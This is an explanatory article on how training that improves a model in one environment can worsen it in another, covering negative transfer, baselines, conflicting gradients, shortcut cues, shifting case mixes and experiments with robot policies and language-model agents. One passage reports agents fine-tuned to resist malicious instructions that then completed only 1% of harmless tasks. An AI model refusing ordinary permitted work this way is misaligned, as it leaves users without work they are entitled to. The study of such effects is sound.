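# Sign reversal when behavioral training transfers to a new environment

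## What does it mean for a training effect to change sign?

In machine learning, a training effect changes sign when training that improves a system's behavior in one setting makes it worse in another. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to correct a simulated robot's movements on two tasks. With the corrections, the robot succeeded in 93.5% of attempts at those tasks. On 18 tasks the network wasn't trained on, the robot succeeded in 1.0% of attempts with the corrections and 23.3% without them.

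A few fixed terms make such results comparable. An intervention is a deliberate change to training (to the data, the reward, the prompt or the method) that someone makes in order to improve behavior. The training environment consists of the tasks, prompts, tools and rewards that the model meets while its developers apply the intervention, and the deployment environment consists of the tasks, prompts, tools and users that it meets after release. The baseline is the model that would exist without the intervention. The effect of an intervention in an environment E is then a difference between two scores:

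effect(E) = score in E with the intervention − baseline's score in E

A higher score always means better behavior. A sign reversal occurs when training has a positive effect in the training environment and a negative effect in another. The two-task corrector lowered success on the 18 other tasks from 23.3% to 1.0%, an effect of −22.3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different robot policy and simulator, where a corrector trained on four tasks raised success on those tasks from 74.6% to 84.1% and lowered it on 12 others.

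Suppose a developer trains a customer-service model to answer questions about refunds accurately. The score is the percentage of accurate answers, and the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Training environment | Deployment environment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 50 |
| With the intervention | 90 | 40 |
| Effect | +30 | −10 |

This is a sign reversal because the trained model scores below the baseline in deployment, 40 against 50, not because its accuracy fell from 90 to 40. If the baseline had scored 25 in deployment, the effect of training there would have been +15, even though the trained model's accuracy would still have fallen by 50 points. Customers' questions may simply be harder than the training questions. An easy deployment environment can also hide harm. If a model scores 90 in training and 92 in deployment, but the baseline would have scored 97 in deployment, training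 has made the model worse there.

An effect is also an average over tasks, so its sign depends on which tasks the environment includes. Huang and colleagues later trained their correctors on 112 tasks, and average success on the 18 other tasks rose by at least 26 points. But success at one of those 18, placing wine on a cabinet, fell from 55% to between 22% and 24% under two of the three training recipes.

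The evidence on sign reversals comes mostly from a few kinds of training. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once, in the hope that what it learns for one will help with the others. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. *Sharing-to-learn and learning-to-share* (Upadhyay, Phlypo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that learns digits from handwriting and then has to read license plates.

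### Results that resemble a reversal

An effect often attenuates in a new environment, meaning that it shrinks without becoming harmful. The correctors trained on 112 tasks raised success on those tasks from 19.1% to about 94%, a gain of about 75 points. On the 18 tasks held out of training, they raised success from 23.3% to between 50.0% and 57.6%, depending on the recipe. This gain was less than half as large, but the correctors still helped substantially on average.

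When the effect shrinks to zero, there is no transfer, but an average near zero can still combine many gains and losses. Huang and colleagues paired each corrected attempt with an uncorrected one from the same starting position, and counted how many failures became successes and how many successes became failures. With a corrector trained on 16 tasks, 15.8% of held-out attempts changed from failure to success and 16.5% from success to failure. The net change of −0.7 points is too small to call a reversal, though roughly a third of all attempts ended differently. With the two-task corrector, 0.5% changed from failure to success and 22.8% from success to failure. The second figure covers nearly every attempt that would have succeeded without correction.

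Harm to a behavior other than the one being trained is a side effect and should be measured separately. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested AI agents fine-tuned to resist malicious instructions. One agent completed 1.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 50.5% for its base model. This drop does not show whether the agent's resistance to attack increased or decreased. Detecting a sign reversal in resistance requires measuring resistance itself in both the training environment and a new one.

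A failure can also stay hidden until the prompt contains a cue, such as a phrase or format found in the training data. Scores in a new environment then look good as long as the test prompts lack the cue. Such a failure can occur without a move to a new environment, since the same cue might have exposed it during training. The definition covers this case if we treat prompts with the cue as a separate environment and compare the model with the baseline there.

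Finally, the metric may have been wrong from the start. Suppose the developer of the refund model had graded answers on how confident they sounded, and training raised confidence but lowered accuracy. If the developer measures accuracy only after release, the effect of training will appear to have changed sign, even though accuracy had already fallen during training. A claim of reversal therefore requires the same valid measure in both environments.

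### Negative transfer

Psychologists studied harmful effects of practice long before machine-learning researchers did. They call it negative transfer when earlier learning interferes with a new task. For example, a driver used to a manual gearbox may try to press a clutch pedal that isn't there when driving an automatic car.

The classic demonstration is the water-jar experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Participants have three jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a given amount of water. One formula, B − A − 2C, solves all the practice problems. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a goal of 100, for example, 127 − 21 − 6 gives the answer. Participants then get a problem on which the formula fails. In the version of the task in *Mind the Trap*, one such problem has jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a goal of 6. The formula gives 9, while A − C gives 6. Ellis and Reingold (2014)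 point out in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* that many participants with practice call problems of this kind unsolvable, while newcomers solve them quickly. The newcomers serve as the baseline, and their success shows that the problem is not hard in itself.

In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned 81 students to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Practice made the students faster. Those given one problem took an average of 32 seconds to solve it, while those given 40 took 18 seconds on their last. On the problem that the practiced formula doesn't solve, 95% of students succeeded without practice, 100% after five or ten practice problems, 75% after 20, and 43% after 40. The harm therefore appeared only after long practice, though the percentages are rough because each group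 had only about 14 students. The experiment comes close to a sign reversal but doesn't quite meet the strict definition, which uses one score for both environments, because the gain was in speed and the loss was in accuracy.

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the first machine-learning study of the problem to *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues, 2005). The task was to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, using data on 3,966 decisions by 21 people. The researchers chose one person as the target, gave their algorithm between 2 and 32 of that person's decisions, and added another person's decisions. The added data improved the predictions when the two people had similar habits, but made them worse than using no extra data when their habits differed.

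The term "negative transfer" has since taken on different meanings in different fields. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in three of them. In multi-task learning, it means interference between tasks that a model learns together. In continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another, it can mean that old knowledge hinders a new task or that a new task erases old knowledge. In fine-tuning, it means that something from the model's earlier training harms performance on the new task. Here, negative transfer means that earlier or additional training makes performance on a target task worse than it would have been without that training.

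Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave the idea a formula. Let S be the data from the source task, T the data from the target task, and A a learning algorithm. Let R(h) be the expected error of a model h on the target task. The negative transfer gap is

NTG = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the algorithm receives no source data. Transfer is negative when the gap is above zero. The gap counts errors and the effect counts successes, so their signs are opposite, and a gap of +12 points in accuracy is an effect of −12. The formula also covers the target task alone. A sign reversal adds the condition that the training helped where it took place.

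### The choice of baseline

The formula uses the same algorithm A on both sides, and Wang and colleagues explain why it must. If a method were instead compared with the best possible algorithm that uses only target data, a mediocre algorithm that ignores the source data would count as negative transfer, although nothing has transferred. If each side used its own best algorithm, negative transfer would be impossible by definition, because an algorithm with access to source data can always ignore them, so the best one can never do worse than the best one without them.

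A rival method is also a poor baseline, because it may suffer from the same harm. Rosenstein and colleagues tested an algorithm that fitted a separate model to each person and tied the models loosely together. It almost always did at least as well as a simpler algorithm that pooled everybody's data. The extra data caused negative transfer between many pairs of dissimilar people, but this showed only when they compared the algorithm with training on the target person's data alone.

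The strength of the baseline matters as much as its kind. In one experiment Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize 31 categories of object in photographs from a digital SLR camera, with product pictures from Amazon as the source data. They spoiled the source data on purpose, distorting each picture with a probability of 30% and, independently, giving it a random label with a probability of 30%. They then varied how many of the target photographs had labels. (The accuracy without source data follows from their other two figures.)

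| Target photographs with labels | Accuracy with source data | Accuracy without source data | Negative transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.9% | 3.6% | −37.3 |
| 10% | 54.8% | 50.4% | −4.4 |
| 30% | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 |
| 50% | 77.6% | 89.7% | +12.1 |

The source data were equally bad throughout, and the classifier that used them became more accurate with every step. Their effect still changed from help to harm because the baseline improved faster. With no labels, the baseline was close to guessing, so a classifier trained on almost any source data would have beaten it. In Rosenstein and colleagues' meeting data, by contrast, the harm faded as the target person's own decisions accumulated, probably because their algorithm could weaken the link it assumed between two people once the data showed they were unlike.

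For an AI model in development, the usual baselines are the model before the intervention, a run that uses the same amount of compute without the intervention, and a rival method. The refund model discussed earlier has 40% accuracy in deployment. If the original model scores 35%, a copy given an equal amount of ordinary further training scores 50%, and a rival method yields 30%, then the effect is +5, −10 or +10 percentage points, respectively. Only the equal-compute run isolates the intervention, because the original model also differs from the new one in the amount of training. The original model is still the right comparison for a company deciding whether to replace it.

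The measured effect of training can also depend on how researchers run the baseline. The robot policy of Huang and colleagues normally carries out eight actions before it plans again, but for the comparison they had it carry out five, as the corrected robot did. The policy succeeded in 41.2% of held-out attempts with eight actions and 23.3% with five. The correctors with 112 training tasks beat the five-action baseline by 27 to 34 points, and still beat the eight-action baseline by 7 to 17. The corrector with 16 training tasks looked harmless against the five-action baseline but would trail the eight-action baseline by almost 19 points.

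Sometimes the baseline can't be measured. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can compute the gap without labels for the target data. A company that releases a model often has a similar problem. It can observe how the model behaves with users, but it can't learn how the baseline would have behaved with them unless it runs both.

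## How can the same training help in one environment and harm in another?

Three mechanisms can make the same training help in one environment and harm in another. An update that improves one task may change shared parameters in a way that worsens another. A cue that the model relies on may mean the opposite in the new environment. Or the mix of cases may change, which can reverse the overall effect even if the effect on each kind of case stays the same. A company that can't run the baseline alongside its released model has to use these causes to judge whether an effect might change sign.

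### Conflicting updates

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let θ be the list of all parameters, and let the loss L_A(θ) measure how badly the network does on task A, so that lower is better. The gradient g_A has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient:

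θ′ = θ − α g_A

where the step size α is a small positive number. Suppose that task B uses the same parameters. For a small step, the change in B's loss is roughly B's gradient entry for each parameter times the change in that parameter, summed over all parameters. This sum is an inner product:

L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ g_B · (θ′ − θ) = −α g_A · g_B

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) gives this derivation, and *Recon* (2023) applies the same formula to networks that learn several tasks at once. The step on A lowers B's loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. A's own loss changes by −α g_A · g_A, which is never positive. For example, if g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−2, 1) and α = 0.01, the step lowers A's loss by about 0.10 and raises B's by about 0.05.

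The formula compares the network after the step with the network before it. An equal-compute baseline would also take a step, on ordinary data with some gradient g_0. B's loss after the step on A minus its loss under this baseline is about −α (g_A − g_0) · g_B. An intervention can therefore have a negative effect on B relative to the baseline even when its step helps B, if ordinary training would have helped B more.

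One step does little harm. *MorphAct* (2026), a study of robot policies, measured how a single update on one task changed the loss on others, and the largest increase was 0.80%. Serious harm has to build up over many steps, and over many steps the formula becomes unreliable. A network with a single parameter is enough to show why. Let

L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ − 0.3)²

and start at θ = 0, where the gradients are −1 and −0.3. Their product is positive, so the formula predicts that training on A will help B.

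| Step size | θ after one step on A | Predicted change in B's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.030 | −0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.150 | −0.025 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.300 | +0.200 |

With the largest step, the predicted change in B's loss is negative, but the loss actually rises. Taking many small steps leads to the same result. As θ moves towards 1, B's loss falls until θ reaches 0.3, then rises, and it is higher than at the start once θ passes 0.6. The prediction is wrong because the formula leaves out curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The next term in the approximation, ½α² g_Aᵀ H_B g_A, includes it through H_B, the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss. With a step size of 1, this term adds 0.5 to the predicted −0.3 and gives the correct change of +0.2.

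Curvature also explains why a negative inner product need not matter much. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) describes conflicting gradients as harmless on their own. They become damaging when one task's gradient is also much larger than the other's and the loss has high curvature, because the formula then overstates the improvement on the dominant task and understates the harm to the other.

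Researchers have described the same pattern in larger networks. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), a network learns a second task after a first. The combined loss on both tasks falls, levels off and then rises, although the second task keeps improving. *Model Merging* (2026) shows how the one-step description becomes less accurate with further training. One pass over the data in a single batch amounts to one gradient step, so the change in the parameters is exactly proportional to the negative gradient. With more passes, the match gradually worsens. The proof covers only plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, not the adaptive optimizers that developers normally use.

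For a long stretch of training there is an exact version of the formula. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, write δ for the total change in the parameters and split the change in B's loss into two parts:

L_B(θ + δ) − L_B(θ) = g_B · δ + ½‖δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature of B's loss in the direction of δ, averaged along the path. If the network has already learned B well, g_B is close to zero, and the curvature term can dominate.

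Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter language model on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. Its mathematics score reached 66.49 after the mathematics stage, fell to 59.90 after question answering and ended at 57.66. Yet when they trained the model on all four subjects at once, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost perpendicular throughout training. Within single modules, the two gradients conflicted in some places and agreed in others, which the measurement across the whole network didn't show. Undoing the question-answering changes in a chosen 1.3% of the network recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while undoing them in a random 1.3% recovered none. Each result comes from one training run, so only the large differences are informative.

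Their scores also show that the sign can depend on what a model has already learned. Question-answering training raised the original model's mathematics score from 43.19 to 55.31, but lowered the score of the model already trained on code and mathematics from 66.49 to 59.90. The same happens in the one-parameter network. Moving the parameter from 0 towards A's best value at first also moves it towards B's, but if it starts at B's best value, any move makes performance on B worse.

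### A cue whose meaning reverses

Reversals also occur when the task stays the same and only the surroundings change. Usually the model has learned a shortcut, a surface feature that correlates with the right answer in training, instead of the intended rule. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The network can succeed on these by telling green backgrounds from beige ones, but it then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

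Colored MNIST is a data set for studying this problem under controlled conditions, built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Images of digits 0 to 4 are first labeled 0, and images of digits 5 to 9 are labeled 1. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so a rule based on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Finally, each image is colored green or red to match the resulting label, except in a set fraction of cases. Color disagrees with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in another, and 90% in the test environment.

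A network that looks only at color would therefore score 80% and 90% in the two training environments, which is higher than the best possible score using shape alone, but it would score only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the training data, which favors relying on color.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
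| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training produces a network that scores 37.4 points above guessing in the training environments and 32.9 points below it in the test environment. The grayscale network is a more useful baseline because it differs only in not seeing color. Compared with that baseline, access to color raises the score by 13.9 points in the training environments and lowers it by 55.9 in the test environment.

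The trained network scores somewhat above the 10% that a rule based only on color would get, so it presumably uses the digits to some extent. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyzes a simplified version in which the input is two bits, one for the digit's group and one for the color. In that version, the ordinary predictor is wrong exactly 90% of the time once the colors flip.

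A cue pushes accuracy below guessing only if it reverses. If color had been random in the test environment, the color rule would have scored 50%, which is equal to guessing but still far worse than the grayscale network. Whether that result counts as a reversal or a lost benefit therefore depends on the baseline. The color rule does harm when color matches the label less than 50% of the time if the baseline is guessing, or less than 75% of the time if the baseline is the best shape rule.

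Arjovsky and colleagues propose an alternative, invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that let the same classifier be optimal in every training environment. Shape qualifies because it predicts the label equally well in both environments, but color does not, because the right confidence in it is 80% in one and 90% in the other. In practice, the method adds a penalty to the training loss, and the penalty grows when rescaling the network's output would lower the loss in any single environment. The method needs training environments in which the cue's reliability differs, so if color had matched the label 80% of the time in both, it would have appeared as stable as shape. The network trained with this method also scores 16.6 points lower in training than the ordinary one, so a developer who selected models by training accuracy would choose the ordinary network, which fails in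 the new environment.

### A changed mix of cases

An average can change sign even if no effect on any kind of case has changed. Suppose that training the refund model adds 10 points of accuracy on routine questions and costs 15 points on disputed charges. (The numbers are again invented.) If p is the share of routine questions, the average effect is

effect = 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

The effect is +5 points in the training environment, where 80% of questions are routine, and −7.5 points in deployment, where 30% are. It is zero when 60% are routine. In general, an intervention that gains a points on one kind of case and loses b points on the other has no net effect when the first kind makes up b/(a + b) of the total.

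Training a model to admit that it doesn't know can help or harm, depending on how many of the questions it faces are unanswerable. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that look up documents before they answer. Fine-tuning one small model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 49.1% to 22.7%. For a larger model, correct abstention rose from 57.0% to 89.7% and accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. If every question counts equally, fine-tuning improves the smaller model's overall performance when more than about 33% of questions are unanswerable, and the larger model's when more than about 51% are. At 40%, it would help the smaller model and harm the larger one. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), by contrast, models fine-tuned to reason at length became more accurate but worse at recognizing unanswerable questions.

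### Carrying an effect to another environment

If only the mix has changed, the effect in the new environment can be calculated without running an experiment there. Statisticians call the general problem transportability. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, introduce it with a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, then

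P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here z is an age group, y is the outcome, and do(x) means the experimenter sets the treatment to x. The asterisk marks New York. Subtracting the same expression for untreated people gives the effect of the treatment. The effect in New York is therefore the average of the effects in each Los Angeles age group, weighted by that age group's share of New York's population.

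The calculation requires the effect on every kind of case in the new environment and the share of each kind there. It also requires a reason to believe that the effect on each kind is the same in both environments. Suppose customers also ask the refund model about gift cards, which never came up in training. If deployment consists of 30% routine questions, 50% disputed charges and 20% gift-card questions, the first two kinds contribute 3 − 7.5 = −4.5 points. The total effect is positive only if training improved accuracy on gift-card questions by more than 22.5 points, and the training data contain no information about that.

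The choice of categories matters just as much. Pearl and Bareinboim consider what happens if the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their age. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills at a younger age, people with equal skills in the two cities differ in age and therefore in their response. For the refund model, question length could similarly stand in for question type. Suppose 90% of short questions were routine in training, so that the effect on short questions was +7.5. If only 50% are routine in deployment, that effect becomes −2.5, even though the effects on routine questions and disputed charges stay the same.

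Reweighting also goes wrong if the treatment itself changes the category, such as a biological marker that lies between a drug and a disease, or the length of a language model's own answers. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw diagrams of cause and effect and mark each mechanism that may differ between the two populations. The same data can call for different formulas depending on where the marks go, so statistics alone can't determine which formula to use. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for determining from such a diagram whether the effect can be calculated and, if so, how.

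In practice the third requirement often fails. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. Adjusting for participants' age, gender, education, income and politics did not account for the differences between sites. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programs in which the mix of participants explained less than 10% of the differences. However, when they put both on a standard scale, the unexplained difference was often smaller than the observed difference in participants, so the observed difference could serve as an upper bound on the unexplained one. They limit this finding to settings like theirs, where every site tried to follow the same procedure.

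The rest of the difference may come from the site itself. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study experiments on small loans in seven countries, where interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differed. They use six countries to predict the effect in the seventh. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but their model has nine country-level terms, so at least four combinations of these terms remain unknown however many households take part.

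One of their examples translates easily to language models. Suppose a training method has an effect of −5 in an environment with neither tools nor long conversations, and +7 in an environment with both. Together the two features add 12 points, but we don't know how much each contributes, so the effect in an environment with tools and short conversations could be anything. If we assume that the contributions simply add up and that neither exceeds 10 points, tools must contribute between 2 and 10. The effect is then between −3 and +5, so we still don't know its sign.

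### Telling the mechanisms apart

A changed mix of cases is the easiest mechanism to recognize. Training has the same effect on each kind of case in both environments, so weighting the effects measured in the training environment by each kind's share of deployment cases reproduces the reversal. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for more complicated data. In its example, a model predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The method divides such a drop into parts due to a larger share of difficult but familiar cases, to unfamiliar cases, and to a changed relation between the inputs and the right answer. It explains a drop in one model's score, so to explain a change in the effect of training, one would apply it to both the trained model and the baseline and subtract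 the baseline's results.

When a cue reverses, learning to rely on it helps in one environment and harms in another, even on inputs that look alike. In Colored MNIST, guessing "1" for a red image is usually right in training and usually wrong in testing, and reweighting red and green images can't fix this. If the images are instead grouped by whether color agrees with the label, the shift becomes a change in the proportions of the two groups, with about 85% agreement in training and 10% in testing. But this grouping requires the correct labels, which aren't available for new inputs in deployment. A direct test of whether a model relies on color is to recolor an image, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer changes.

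Harm from conflicting updates looks different, because it appears on a fixed set of test questions. It varies with the amount of training and with what the model knew beforehand, and restoring some of the old parameters reduces it. Brief retraining may also reverse it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a short return to training on mathematics raised the score from 57.66 to 66.04, almost its earlier peak. More than one mechanism can operate in the same case, since a cue that reverses between environments also makes their gradients conflict. When the model has learned a shortcut, though, the changed cue explains the harm, and the conflicting gradients are only how that harm reaches the parameters.

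## Where has reinforcement learning produced reversals?

The clearest reversals come from experiments that train a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions), freeze it, and then run it on tasks outside its training. The agent doesn't learn from the new tasks, so its score on them directly reflects the effect of the earlier training.

### Robot policies with a learned correction

The corrector with which Huang and colleagues nearly wiped out a robot's success on 18 held-out tasks is one of three that they trained on the same two tasks. All three work on top of a frozen base policy that had already learned every task, including the held-out ones. The base policy proposes the robot's next five actions, B. The corrector receives this proposal along with camera images, the instruction and the robot's position, together called c, and outputs the actions A that the robot carries out.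 It earns a reward when the robot completes the task. The recipes differ in how they keep A close to B:

- Replacement: A = π(c). The corrector outputs complete actions of its own, and its training loss includes a penalty that grows with the squared difference between A and B.
- Penalized addition: A = B + Δ(c). The corrector outputs a change to the proposal, under the same penalty.
- Bounded addition: A = B + Λ r(c), where every entry of r lies between −1 and 1. Λ sets the largest change allowed in each coordinate, and changes within that limit carry no penalty.

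The base policy alone succeeded in 18% of attempts on the two source tasks. For correctors trained on 2, 16 and 112 source tasks, the table shows the success rate on those two tasks, then the effect on success in the held-out tasks, in percentage points.

| Recipe | Success on the two source tasks | Held-out effect, 2 source tasks | Held-out effect, 16 source tasks | Held-out effect, 112 source tasks |
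|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 87.0% | −17.6 | +16.4 | +34.2 |
| Penalized addition | 92.0% | −3.5 | +21.2 | +30.3 |
| Bounded addition | 93.5% | −22.3 | −0.7 | +26.7 |

With two source tasks, every recipe produced a reversal. The replacement corrector, for example, succeeded in 5.4% of held-out attempts, against 23.0% for the base policy. Penalized addition did only slight harm, with a 95% interval of −5.9 to −1.1 points. That interval accounts for variation in the robot's starting positions but not between training runs, and each two-task corrector was trained only once. However, these comparisons use the weaker, five-action version of the base policy. Against the eight-action version, even the penalized-addition corrector would trail by about 21 points.

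More source tasks reduced the harm under every recipe. Correctors turned between 14% and 23% of held-out attempts from success to failure when trained on two source tasks, but between 5% and 10% when trained on 112. With 16 source tasks, the bounded corrector had an average effect near zero but still produced a reversal in unfamiliar scenes. It gained 12.3 points on seven tasks set in the same scenes as its source tasks and lost 9.0 points on the other eleven.

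Harm also depends on how often the base policy already succeeds, because a success rate near zero has little room to fall. On the nine held-out tasks that the base policy almost never solved, the 112-task correctors added between 31 and 42 points. On the five that it solved at least half the time, the replacement and penalized correctors added 15 to 18 points, but the bounded one lost 2.

One reason may be that the bounded corrector learned something close to a constant push. When Huang and colleagues replaced the 112-task corrector's output with its average over the source tasks, success fell by only 3.2 points, within the margin of error. The same replacement lowered success by 18.1 and 12.0 points for the other two recipes. This test covered only the 112-task correctors, but there is no particular reason to expect a constant push that suits two tasks to suit eighteen others. Halving the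 bounded corrector's changes at run time raised held-out success from 49.3% to 58.3%.

In the second robot experiment, which used a two-armed robot, the four-task corrector lowered success on the 12 other tasks from 71.0% to 25.2%. It turned 6% to 24% of attempts from success to failure on three tasks that involve pressing or clicking, and 34% to 98% on the other nine. Halving the corrections helped only a little here.

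Broad training offers little protection against later narrow training. Huang and colleagues further trained the 112-task bounded corrector on a single new task, where it reached about 95% success. On 16 of its old tasks, its success rate fell from 87% to 5.4%, well below the base policy's 24.4%. The penalized corrector fell from 89% to 24.6%, about level with the base policy. When half of each training batch consisted of recorded attempts at the old tasks, its success rate on those tasks was 54.2%, and it did no worse on the new one.

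### Language-model agents

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments, then tested them in the other four. Training in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows instructions, produced the largest reversal. Compared with its scores before training, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 67.0 to 88.8 in BabyAI and fell from 28.6 to 10.3 in WebShop, a simulated online store.

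Most pairs of environments show no such harm. The two models and five training environments give 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, of which 28 rose and 12 fell. The average change was a gain of about 3.4 points, and nine of the 12 declines were smaller than 2.5 points, so some of them may be noise. The three large declines look different once the other model's result stands beside them. (SearchQA is a question-answering environment with a search engine, and ALFWorld simulates household chores.)

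| Trained in | Tested in | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | WebShop | 15.3 → 28.4 | 28.6 → 10.3 |
| BabyAI | ALFWorld | 13.2 → 4.5 | 26.6 → 28.1 |
| SearchQA | ALFWorld | 13.2 → 12.1 | 26.6 → 16.8 |

Xi and colleagues attribute the fall in the WebShop score to BabyAI's list of available actions, which the agent sees at every step. In their account, the agent comes to depend on the list and then fails to choose valid actions in environments without one. This would be a shortcut of the kind described earlier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model had the same list and its WebShop score nearly doubled. A developer who had first tried BabyAI training on the smaller model would have expected it to help the larger one in WebShop too.

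Training the larger model in TextCraft, a crafting game, raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0, again below the original score. By contrast, an agent trained in WebShop scored 86.5 there and still scored 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. Reinforcement learning in a second environment therefore did little damage to what the agent had just learned in the first, though it could damage abilities that neither stage had trained.

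A low baseline can hide a reversal. In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) observed that scores in unseen environments dropped as scores in the training environment rose. Their eight-billion-parameter model began with almost no success in two of the four environments they wanted to study, and a score near zero can't fall. So they first gave it 20 steps of training in WebShop, which raised its score to 34.4%, and trained another version on expert demonstrations for SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. During later reinforcement learning, the demonstrations helped maintain performance in the environments they covered, but performance in the others dropped significantly. Having the model reason step by step during training helped preserve its performance in other environments, though it didn't always raise its score in the training environment.

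Two other works provide similar but less detailed evidence. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models that act on images and found that narrow training could cause negative transfer, while training on categories with varied sub-skills transferred broadly. Both effects were stronger in tasks with many turns. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), cites studies in which training only on very hard problems, such as those from a mathematics olympiad qualifier, raised scores on similar problems but lowered them on simpler tasks such as basic programming.

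### Questions without an answer

Mathematics training can also make a model worse at recognizing that a problem has no solution. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every training problem had an answer, so this reply never earned a reward. After training, one seven-billion-parameter model replied "I don't know" to 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The rate dropped for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

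Whether this is a sign reversal or a side effect depends on the score. If the score is accuracy on solvable problems, refusal is a separate behavior, and a change in it is a side effect. But a single score can cover both behaviors if it counts a response as right when it solves a solvable problem or declines an unsolvable one. Shi and colleagues use this rule as their reward once they add unanswerable problems to the training data. Under this rule, standard training lowered the score on the unanswerable word problems by 22 points. The gain on solvable problems is less well documented, because their main comparison lists mathematics accuracy only after training. The cause resembles the most extreme change in the mix of cases, since the share of unanswerable questions goes from 0% in training to 100% in the test.

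The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made, for example, by deleting a key fact. The same model then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 4% and did not learn to refuse until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

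Refusal also spread to factual questions, and the seven-billion-parameter model declined 99% of the unanswerable ones. That figure is hard to interpret because all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that refused nearly every factual question, answerable or not, would have scored just as well.

### Earlier training that hinders later learning

In older experiments, the agent usually keeps learning in the new environment. Its earlier training does harm if the agent ends up performing worse than one that started there with random parameters. This is a less direct kind of reversal, because the final score depends on the new training as well as the old.

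Joshi and Chowdhary (2018), in *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice*, trained an agent to swing up a pendulum and balance it by applying torque to the right, to the left or not at all. The new environment had the same pendulum but reversed the effect of the control, so the old policy applied torque in the wrong direction. An agent that started from the old policy got stuck at a much lower average reward than one that learned from scratch. It never balanced the pendulum, and it used more training data.

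Their own method avoids the problem by learning how the new environment responds to actions before using the old policy. Suppose that action a in state s leads to the state F(s) + Ba in the old environment and F(s) − Ba in the new one. The method estimates the new rule from random actions. It then subtracts the state that a would produce in the new environment from the state it would produce in the old one, which gives 2Ba, and divides this by the new control effect, −B. Adding the result, −2a, to the old action gives −a, which produces the state that a would have produced in the old environment. The old policy is therefore still useful once the agent has learned which way the controls work.

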